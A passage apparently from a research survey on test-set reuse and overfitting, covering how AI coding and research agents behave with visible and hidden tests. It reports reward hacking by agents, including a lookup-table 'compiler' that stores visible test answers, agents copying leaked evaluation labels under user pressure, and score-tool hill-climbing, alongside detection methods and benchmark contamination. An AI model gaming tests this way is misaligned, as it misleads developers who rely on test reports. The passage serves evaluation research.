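Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the images' difficulty, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for the boosting attack. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, the value inside Φ falls equally for every classifier. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely, since the value fell by about 0.45 for both the best and the weakest model in the table. The best model lost fewer percentage points only because scores near 100% change little when that value falls, so its smaller drop is not evidence that it copes better with new images.

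On ImageNet, the same value fell by about 0.31 for AlexNet and by 0.34 to 0.36 for the later models in the table. Overfitting would produce a larger fall for later models, but so would a wider spread of difficulty among the new images. The difference is also only about one percentage point of accuracy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new ImageNet images were harder than intended. The replication team had matched them to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who chose an image as an example of its class, but ten workers can measure this only roughly. Most photographs on Flickr are poorer examples of their class than the ones ImageNet's makers kept. If seven or eight workers out of ten chose a Flickr photograph, its measured frequency was therefore probably too high, while the same result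 for an original ImageNet image was probably too low.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, and overfitting is only one possible cause.

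Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive overfitting could still have lowered every model's new score by roughly the same amount, which would not change the slopes. To detect this, they would need a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden for years. They knew of no such set for either benchmark.

### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle competitions come close to that design, because the organisers usually split one pool of test items at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, the comparison by Roelofs and colleagues mentioned earlier, covers more than a hundred of these competitions and reports "little evidence of substantial overfitting" across different kinds of data, scoring rules, models and competitors.

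Some competitors did overfit. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, the team that led the running leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the leaderboard, semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise the displayed score. Its plotted results peak sharply on the private tier but not on the final tier. The winner's lead, however, held up when researchers repeatedly resampled the final data.

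*MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions. It reports that entries sometimes overfitted the running leaderboard, so it compares agents with human competitors on the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots scores on both leaderboards over time and identifies the competitions with the largest average differences. The average difference alone does not show the cause. A gap already present in the first week probably comes from a difference between the two sets of items, whereas a gap that widens as submissions accumulate suggests overfitting.

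A small final tier can also make a leader look overfitted. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search engine leaderboard with 5,793 test queries, whose organisers checked the leading system on 45 private queries. On average over repeated resampling, the system ranked third or fourth on the private queries, depending on the metric. Its rank also varied much more than on the larger set, as it would with so few queries even if nobody had overfitted.

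Kaggle's rules make overfitting less attractive than it is elsewhere. Submission limits slow down any search. Because prizes depend on the final tier, competitors also have a reason to distrust tiny gains on the running leaderboard, whereas researchers who publish scores on a benchmark with a single test set do not.

### Four explanations

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, suggest that test sets remain valid despite reuse because competing models are similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. If errors were independent, two models would agree on about 62% of images, but the average pair agreed on 85%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of images and wrong on another 4.7%, so nearly a third of the test set could not distinguish any two of them.

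Similar models make many of the same errors, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is correct on 15% of 50,000 images. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with 0.27 if their errors were independent. Picking the higher score therefore adds less bias.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, fixed in advance, can have their accuracy measured to within one percentage point on a test set of 50,000 images, with 95% confidence. The ordinary union bound gives 257,397. Accounting for the 85% agreement between models raises this about fourfold. If they also assume that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent, the number reaches 100 million.

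Even these increases allow little additional adaptive feedback. Two exact scores on 50,000 images could lead an analyst to any of 2.5 billion third models. If the answers are yes or no, going from 257,397 models to 100 million allows fewer than nine more answers. Mania and colleagues prove a stronger adaptive guarantee for cases where a small set of representative models resembles everything the analyst might have submitted. Nobody can check this condition directly, because it concerns models that researchers would have built if their scores had been different. Some indirect support comes from an automated search for image classifiers, where 20 randomly chosen models agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 items, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent.

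Another explanation is that tasks with many classes are harder to overfit. The attack described earlier gained only about 3% on ImageNet after 5,000 queries, which supports this explanation for deliberate attackers. It does not explain the results on the rebuilt test sets well. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and researchers had probably tuned more on it than on ImageNet because experiments on it take less compute, but Recht and colleagues found no more sign of overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

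According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) define "natural analysts", who give more weight to recent results or stay close to their earlier choices, and prove better guarantees for them than for an adversary. A boosting attacker behaves differently, because its final vote uses the results of hundreds of earlier submissions at once. An ordinary developer who remembers mainly the last few experiments could not carry out that vote. This argument applies less to automated developers, which can keep a complete record.

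Arora and Zhang (2021) propose that successful methods have short descriptions. They imagine describing a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set since its release. If the referee can rebuild the model from a few words, it is one of only a few models with descriptions that short, and the counting argument for transcripts applies to descriptions instead. A researcher may have seen thousands of scores, but most of that information is absent from the final model's description.

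### Research agents on eight datasets

Human researchers can't forget what they learned from a test set, which makes Arora and Zhang's proposal hard to test on them. Bertran and colleagues used AI agents, because a new agent starts with no memory of earlier experiments. All the agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. The eight tasks were to predict income from census data, classify synthetic gene-expression data, judge the sentiment of film reviews, classify CIFAR-10 images, classify ImageNet images, train a diffusion model on images, train a language model, and predict which of two answers people prefer.

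Each dataset had a training set, a validation set and a holdout set that only the researchers could use. The experiment then had three steps:

1. An *explorer* repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A *compressor* read the explorer's logs and described the method behind each new best model in at most 64 or 32 tokens.
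3. A *reproducer* received this description and the training data, wrote its own program and trained a model. It had no access to the explorer's code or to any validation feedback, and its instructions ruled out searching over settings.

Even when the explorers saw exact scores, their validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight datasets. The income and sentiment tasks have only two classes, so a large number of classes cannot explain the low overfitting there. The explorers also logged every round, so they could look back at their earlier results.

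The reproducers matched the explorers on 38 of 41 new best models, with either 32 or 64 tokens. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues shortened the description of a language-model recipe that included about 30 non-standard choices. Performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at eight, when the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the network's design.

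The criterion for a match was loose, since a reproducer passed if its validation result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. For an explorer with 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.3% would pass while making nearly twice as many errors. Bertran and colleagues also ran reproducers with blank descriptions on six of the datasets. These reached 91.1% on sentiment and 79.2% on income, while the explorers with one-bit feedback finished at 94.3% and 81.9%. A blank description would probably have passed on both tasks, so the eight matches there are weak evidence of compression. The gene-expression task is more informative. A blank description led to 61.8% accuracy, an explorer with one-bit feedback reached 74.9%, and all four 32-token descriptions passed.

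The agents also can't stand in for Arora and Zhang's referee, because Claude was trained on years of published work about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A few words can therefore specify methods that earlier researchers chose partly because they scored well on those test sets. The token count doesn't include this older information. The holdout scores wouldn't reveal it either, because Bertran and colleagues split the standard evaluation images at random into validation and holdout sets, and any overfitting from the previous decade would raise both scores. The gene-expression data have no such history, which is another reason to give that task more weight.

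In the second experiment, explorers received only the capped one-bit feedback described earlier. On all eight datasets, their holdout results matched or slightly exceeded those of explorers with exact scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and every difference was within the calculated margin.

Bertran and colleagues conclude that much of the useful feedback is coarse, because agents often choose between quite different methods whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes/no answer. On the classification tasks, the agents also had between 20,000 and 1.28 million training examples, and could have set some aside to measure their own progress, as a software developer uses the public tier. One-bit feedback might hurt performance more on tasks with little public data or where most improvements are small.

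### When agents can see the validation items

If a model scores well only because of quirks in the validation set, a short description of the method should not reproduce its score. To test this, Bertran and colleagues encouraged agents to overfit. They told the agents that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation metric and let them read the validation items and labels. They also made some tasks easier to memorise, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and making some labels wrong.

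The agents trained their models on the validation data. Of 102 new best models, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than their holdout result. The compressor and reproducer then tried to recreate all 102 models, this time with descriptions of up to 128 tokens.

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Validation result over 10% better than holdout | 38 | 0 |
| Smaller difference | 6 | 58 |

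Failure to reproduce flagged all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. If the 102 models were independent, seeing no misses in 38 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. Models from the same run are closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

This overfitting was easy to detect because the agents had trained on the validation items, which the reproducers did not have. The cause was leakage, not adaptation to feedback. The experiment shows that reproduction can reveal gross exploitation, but not whether it would catch a two-point rise from adapting to hundreds of scores. Reproduction can also raise a false alarm when 128 tokens are too few to describe a sound method.

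An owner could still use the method as an audit before a final run, though this requires one more training run or rebuild. The auditor would give the public tests and a short description of the program to a developer who has seen no private feedback, then compare the rebuilt program with the original on the private tier. If the rebuilt program does much worse, the owner has a reason to inspect the original. Telling either developer the result would count against the query budget.

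### Small false gains along the way

A final score can be nearly right even when many of the decisions behind it were wrong. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover, up to eight in each of 200 rounds. The simplest rule kept the change with the largest gain on a fixed set of 2,000 items. Over 30 runs, it accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them (about 19%) brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 items. Another rule did slightly worse, as 20.7% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement.

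The final programs were still about seven points better than the starting one. The reused items overstated the simplest rule's gain by only 0.43 points, whereas the union bound for 1,600 candidates fixed in advance allows an error of 5.3 points. With 10,000 items instead of 2,000, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but 71 accepted changes were still false. The larger test set improved the final estimate more than the individual decisions.

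REUSE, the paper's own rule, accepted no false changes and ended with almost the same accuracy as the simplest rule. With 2,000 items, it accepted about three changes per run, compared with 13 for the simplest rule. Most of the small changes the simplest rule accepted therefore added little in total. These changes matter more when each one makes a program harder to maintain, or when a developer wants to know which idea worked.

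### Overtuning and choosing what to publish

Automated searches over a model's settings can do more damage. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this kind of overfitting "overtuning". According to Bertran and colleagues, their reanalysis of many earlier experiments found that it was common and usually mild, but that the search sometimes chose settings that generalised worse than the defaults it had started from.

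Validation set size helps explain how this can happen when ImageNet shows so little overfitting. Suppose a search tries 100 settings, all with a true accuracy of 80% and with independent errors. On 200 validation items, the top scorer will get about 87%. On 50,000 items, it will get about 80.4%. If the default setting has a true accuracy of 81%, a search on 200 items will usually pick a worse setting instead. Real settings tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but developers often tune on small validation sets that nobody else checks.

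Selecting the highest score can mislead even when every candidate gets new tests. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes on pairs of answers. A 2025 audit found that providers had tested many private variants of their models there and published the best. Suppose a provider tries 20 equally good variants, and the chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of ten points. The highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average, even though no variant was adapted to the votes. If the provider also uses the ratings to design the next variants, adaptation adds to the problem. Collecting new votes for the chosen variant and publishing only that rating would remove the selection bias, as a final tier does. Publishing the number of variants would at least let readers allow for the bias.

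## How coding agents behave with visible and hidden tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop, seeing the output of each step before it chooses the next. When a project comes with tests, the agent can run them after every change and continue until they all pass. A developer who delegates a large program to an agent may never read most of the code, so the test report becomes her main evidence that it works. These tests form a public tier because the agent can see both their contents and their results.

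An agent can also pass tests by *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without accomplishing the intended task. The earlier example of a sorting function that always returns an empty list was invented, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a real case. GenProg, a system that evolved code automatically, produced an empty list because the tests checked only whether the output was in order. Hidden tests expose many such programs, but they would miss this one if they also checked only the order. Researchers have therefore begun to use the drop in score from visible to hidden tests to measure reward hacking.

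### Single features and combined features

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around this drop. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to write a complete program from a specification. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The reference solutions pass every test. The researchers define

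reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, each with three strategies for choosing which version of a program to develop further. In most settings, the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Their scores on the hidden tests were much lower, and for Claude Code the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

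One of the largest gaps came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and output the stored answer. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it passed fewer visible tests. The search strategy, AIDE, which several of the same researchers had developed, selects by visible score, so it chose the lookup table. A single bit of feedback showing which version did better on a private tier would have been enough to keep the real compiler.

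The table compares these two programs with two others that Zhao and colleagues examined.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | Stored answers to the visible tests |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | Unfinished |
| Database | 100% | 35% | Features work alone but not together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | Accepts invalid programs |

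The gap between visible and hidden scores is a poor guide to quality. The unfinished compiler has a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler but passes about half as many hidden tests, and a program that passes no tests has no gap. When every agent scores nearly 100% on the visible tests, the gap nearly equals the hidden failure rate. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for models that did worse on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Since visible scores were almost equal, this means weaker models' programs failed more hidden tests, which might have happened without any gaming.

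### What else can cause the gap

Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as gaming, because the hidden tests add no requirements. Their own inspection of the programs supports a weaker claim, since deliberate exploits were rare and many more programs had features that failed in combination or mishandled unusual cases. The researchers describe the database in the table as a natural result of working on one feature at a time, not a deliberate hack.

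Combined tests are also harder to pass. If a program handles each use of a feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will pass 95% of single-feature tests but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of tests that need five features. That 18-point gap would appear even if the agent had never run a visible test. An owner could separate the two causes by also holding back some single-feature tests, chosen at random. A drop from visible to hidden single-feature tests would point to adaptation, and any further drop on the combined tests would reflect their difficulty.

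Claude's C Compiler shows that a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under continuous human supervision, and nobody optimised it for SpecBench. Its development relied on the GCC torture suite, a standard collection of over 900 C programs. Most of the hidden tests the compiler failed check whether it rejects invalid programs, which the torture suite doesn't test because all its programs are valid. The torture suite also supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests. Since the compiler passes that whole suite, it must have passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

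Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, a change of about three tests because the task has only 11 hidden ones. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. More visible tests help when they reveal a broken feature that the agent is able to write correctly.

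Experiments in an appendix to *SpecBench* come closer to overfitting in the statistical sense. Agents worked through 100 rounds of changes on ten optimisation problems. The visible score was based on a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score on the full set. In 44% of runs without any safeguard, the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't. This can happen without cheating, because a search that keeps the best of 100 versions tends to keep those that scored well partly by chance.

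### Pressure to raise a visible score

Agents behave differently when they can read the correct answers. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) adapted 34 Kaggle tasks so that the evaluation file in the agent's workspace included the correct labels. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the agent's score on this file and asked the agent to improve it. The researchers kept a separate set of labels hidden. In a small preliminary trial on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% accuracy on the visible labels in all ten runs, but their average accuracy on the hidden labels stayed near 81%.

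The main experiment had 1,326 runs across 13 models. A language-model judge found that the agent had exploited the visible labels in 403 runs (30%). (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each family of models fit the lower figure.) OpenAI's models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while Anthropic's more often added them to the training data. Four people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 197 of 214 items. The judge's errors were more often missed exploits than false positives.

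To measure the effect of pressure, the researchers varied the tone of the user's messages. They ran each tone once for every combination of three tasks and four models, so each row of the table covers 12 runs.

| Tone | Example | Exploits by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
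| High | "Push harder and beat the current best now!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Abusive | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

Exploitation started earlier under stronger pressure, except that abuse seemed to delay it again. With so few runs, that reversal could easily be chance. Neither high pressure nor abuse gave better results on the hidden tests than medium pressure.

In the main experiment, which used high-pressure messages, all 12 runs eventually exploited the labels. A reminder to treat the labels as held-out test data reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning, calibration or prediction reduced it to one. The abstract reports the drop from 12 runs to one as a fall from 100% to 8.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate under the ban extends up to 38%.

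The original instructions told agents to improve the score within the rules of the task and did not forbid using the labels, so some of the fall may come from clearer rules. The softer reminder is more revealing because it described the labels as evaluation data. Claude Opus 4.6 reread it during a task on old Japanese script and decided not to train on the labels, but then copied them into its submission. It got a perfect visible score and a hidden score of 0.01 out of 1.

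Asking agents to check their own work for reward hacking had less consistent effects. In the *SpecBench* appendix, agents reviewed their own history whenever the visible score improved. The share of cases where only the visible score improved fell from 79% to 59% on tasks to speed up graphics-chip code, but rose from 44% to 65% on the optimisation problems.

More capable models exploited the visible labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that stronger models had smaller gaps, because an agent must notice the shortcut to copy labels, while most of SpecBench's gap comes from programs the agent could not get right.

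These exploits show that a public score is very weak evidence once an agent has both the answers and a reason to use them. None of this measures how quickly feedback makes a hidden test set unreliable, because the exploits are leakage, and an agent could copy every label without receiving a score.

### A pass/fail check as a tool

Agents can also use restricted feedback to find out whether they have finished. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BackendForge*, tested this with 56 tasks in which an agent must write the server side of a web application. The agent receives a written specification and a formal description of every request the server must handle. To succeed, its program must pass all the hidden tests for the task, about 141 on average. In the standard version, the agent writes its own tests and submits its program without any feedback from the hidden tests.

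In a second version, the agent could call a tool that ran the hidden tests and returned pass or fail. After a failure, the tool also reported which phase had failed, such as building the program, starting it or running the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, solved two of the 56 tasks without the tool and seven with it, including the original two. If the tool made no difference, five changed results would all go in the same direction about one time in 16. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and wasn't compared with an agent that worked for longer.

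The failure phase tells the agent almost nothing about the hidden tests here. Whether a program builds and starts does not depend on those tests, so the agent learns about them only from the verdict on the tests themselves. If the agent stops at its first pass, it could have written all its attempts in advance, as with the developer who keeps retrying. If the 141 tests were independent draws, a program that passed them all without feedback would have a true pass rate of at least 97.9%, with 95% confidence. If the tool allowed ten attempts, this lower bound would fall only to 96.3%.

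That calculation is the best available argument that the gains are real, because the experiment can't test for overfitting. The tool runs the same tests that decide the final result, so any program that passes the check counts as a success. To find out whether the five extra programs work more generally, Guo and colleagues would need to run them on tests that weren't used for feedback.

A "fail" with no details is also hard to act on. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received its ninth failure, wrote that it had done everything it could think of, and submitted the broken program even though it had checks left. The research agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment did well with one-bit answers partly because they could measure their own progress on plentiful training data, whereas an agent writing a server has only the specification and whatever tests it thinks of.

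### An exact score on request

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents a much more generous tool, which compared their current answers with the correct ones and returned a full score whenever they asked. The four tasks were to estimate the distances of 20 galaxies from images, answer 152 astronomy questions, classify 613 DNA sequences and predict the structures of 300 RNA molecules. Two open-weight models, Qwen-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, made 4,800 runs with the tool.

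An agent could use such a tool for *hill-climbing*, meaning adjusting the answers by trial and error until the score rises. The researchers flagged a run if the agent called the tool at least five times and, before at least half of the repeat calls, only edited files and ran no code. They flagged 210 runs, or 4.4%. The galaxy task had the highest rates, at 10% for one model and 15% for the other. Some agents there called the tool up to 111 times while tuning the last step of their method.

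The 4.4% figure is not an estimate of overfitting, because the rule would not flag an agent that adapts to the answers by changing a setting, rerunning its program and checking the score again. Between 8% and 22% of runs, depending on the task and model, called the tool at least five times. The tool uses the same answers as the final score, so the study has no untouched data that could show how much of any gain was false.

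Wiedmann and colleagues report that excluding the flagged runs barely changes the results. On the three tasks where a specialised scientific model beats a general language model, they measured how much of the gap the agent closed.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, flagged runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-122B | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.878 |

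Their description fits Qwen-122B. For Step-3.7-Flash, the tool's total benefit was only 0.024, and removing the flagged runs cuts that by nearly half.

The agents' restraint may partly reflect a lack of skill. On the astronomy questions, they could have recovered every answer within a few hundred calls by changing one answer at a time and checking the score, but almost none tried. They also relied on a specialised astronomy model that was right about 67% of the time, although a general language model answering directly scored about 97%. Even though they could request an exact score, both agent models averaged only about 72%. An agent that used the feedback better could have raised its score honestly by dropping the specialised model, or dishonestly by extracting the answers.

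The tool changed how agents checked their work much more than instructions did. Without it, prompts demanding verification raised the share of runs that compared answers with reference data from 19% to only 22%. With the tool, the share roughly tripled regardless of the prompt. An owner who wants an agent to consult a private tier should therefore provide the check as a tool and build the query budget into it.

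### Hidden tests or a judge that reads the code

Gabor and colleagues compared two ways to catch reward hacking, running hidden tests and having a language model read the program. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with most of the tests in a file the agent could read and edit. They held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and did not tell the agents. A language model judge received the problem and the finished program, and classified the program as reward hacking, a heuristic that works only in some cases, or a legitimate attempt. People reviewed the suspicious cases.

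Across Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three heuristics from Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. Some programs with stored answers failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden scores would not have flagged them.

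On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge missed no cases of reward hacking and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to what the judge could already detect. But the evidence is thin. The judges' results cover 12 cases of reward hacking by two agents, and the reported rates imply that only about four were on problems with sound tests. GPT-5 missed two of the 12, both on problems with an incorrect test. Nobody reviewed most of the programs that raised no suspicion, so these numbers would not include hacks that every method missed.

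Contest programs are also short enough for a judge to read in full. Gabor and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that judges did much worse on SWE-bench, where the code belongs to large software projects. SpecBench's programs can be tens of thousands of lines long, and a database whose features fail only in combination contains nothing that looks like cheating.

The comparison is strongest as an argument against using the gap to detect reward hacking. A hidden test can score a program correctly without showing why it failed. The four programs that failed hidden tests without reward hacking were false alarms for a detector, but a user who ran them on the same inputs would still have received a wrong answer or waited too long for a correct one. Hidden tests also take little enough compute to run first, so the judge has to examine only the programs that fail.

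### When the tests themselves are faulty

Hidden tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. Nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems had tests that contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several correct answers. In one, an agent had to give a pair of numbers. For the input 1, any positive number followed by 1 was correct, but the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. An agent could hardly pass without storing that answer. Codex stored answers on four of the nine problems, compared with about one in 145 on the others. An owner who counted those four as ordinary reward hacking would blame the agent for a fault in the suite.

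BackendForge is a clear example of a test suite that was incomplete without any gaming. Guo and colleagues began with 7,250 tests and used language models to look for requirements those tests had missed. They added a test only if it exposed a fault in their own reference program, the specification supported it, and the repaired program passed all the other tests. This added 640 tests, an increase of 9%.

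| Model | Tasks passed with the original tests | Tasks passed with all tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 of 56 | 16 of 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 of 56 | 10 of 56 |

The agents in this comparison had received no feedback from either set of tests, so the fall can't come from adapting to the original tests. The programs already had the faults that the added tests exposed. The added tests also reversed the ranking of the two models.

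When a program must pass every test, a few extra tests can greatly lower the pass rate. Each task has about 11 new tests. If programs that passed the original tests each had an independent 6% chance of failing each new one, about half of them would fail at least one. An owner who adds hidden tests during a project should rerun earlier versions on the enlarged suite. Otherwise, a drop in the pass rate caused by the stricter suite can look like a decline in the agent's work.

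### Held-out tests for automated alignment researchers

In their study of automated alignment researchers, described earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided the main limitation of the two tool experiments by testing the agents' methods on a benchmark not used in the search. The top-scoring methods all beat the untrained model on that benchmark, so the gains carried over in direction, though not necessarily in size.

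Beating the untrained model on the hidden benchmark is easier than keeping the whole improvement. A method that gained 30 points on the scored benchmarks and three on the hidden one would still beat the untrained model. But a separate benchmark is a harder check than a random half of the same questions, because a method that suits only one way of measuring the failure can do poorly on it, even if the agents never overfitted individual questions.

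This seems to have happened when the agents optimised for a single benchmark and the gains did not carry over. The agents never saw the test questions in either version, so hiding the questions was not enough to prevent it. Scoring each method on several benchmarks made it harder for a method to succeed by suiting just one, much as adding combined tests helped with SpecBench's database.

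## Routes to the answers that bypass the feedback

If hidden answers reach a submission by a route other than the permitted feedback, the margins no longer hold, and neither a query budget nor a larger suite protects the score. For example, a program with a true pass rate of 80% that already contains the answers to a fifth of the tests will score about 84%. Luck alone could explain that error on 1,000 tests, but on 100,000 tests the margin for luck is only 0.4 points and the score is still four points too high. If the answers to both tiers have leaked, the gap between the tiers' scores won't reveal it.

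### Test items in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked tests in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

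Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, although it solved all six problems that had not been flagged as leaked. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the rest, judging by the published figures. If the rest were clean and equally hard, memorisation added about five points to the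 GSM8K score, whereas the adjustment removed 74. But the model may also have memorised items that it didn't write out, so the true inflation could be larger.

Controlled training experiments give clearer evidence that contamination improves test results. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added known numbers of copies of a mathematics test set to the training data. With a single copy, models had a lower error than the researchers estimated was possible with any amount of training on uncontaminated data. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in much larger commercial models.

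Agents can also carry knowledge of hidden tests into a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined whether Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a collection of command-line tasks. The model did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. On a task to write a harmony in the style of Bach, it listed all four vocal ranges that the tests checked, although the instructions gave none.

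An automated judge made these counts, and a more capable model might guess more rules from convention. The paper cites a finding from Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) that guessing explains less well. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

Scores on altered tasks are harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 84% on 89 software tasks to 68% on modified versions of the same tasks. The modified versions may simply be harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

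Tests for contamination can produce both false positives and false negatives. One common method gives a model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models can complete text word for word without having trained on it, and that later training can hide real contamination. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that a test set is unseen.

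### Questions sent to the model's owner

Hidden questions can leak when an evaluator sends them to a commercial model, because the evaluator can't check whether the company keeps them. ARC Prize accepts this risk for its semi-private tasks. Evaluators can avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers, but companies rarely hand over the weights of their best models.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, propose running the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose processor encrypts everything held in memory. Even the operator of the computer can't read the contents. The processor also signs a digital fingerprint of the software that is running, and the evaluation proceeds as follows:

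1. The model's owner and the evaluator each check the fingerprint against the software they have agreed to use.
2. The owner uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
3. The enclave runs the evaluation, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

The researchers tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and safety questions from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

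The pilot still required trusting Google. Some of Google's code for running the model stayed closed to inspection because replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the report on the software. The design depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions. The arrangement therefore protects better against accidental logging than against a deliberate attempt by Google to see them.

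An evaluator without such an arrangement should treat every question sent to a company as used. The tested model's score is still valid, but the questions may no longer be hidden from that company's next model.

### Answers the agent can look up

An agent with internet access can find answers that were never in its training data. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched past evaluation records for such cases. They define cheating by its effect on the measurement, so an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. The table gives the share of records in which an agent succeeded by cheating. Cybench uses puzzles from past security competitions, SWE-bench Verified uses old bugs in public software, and CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a particular security flaw.

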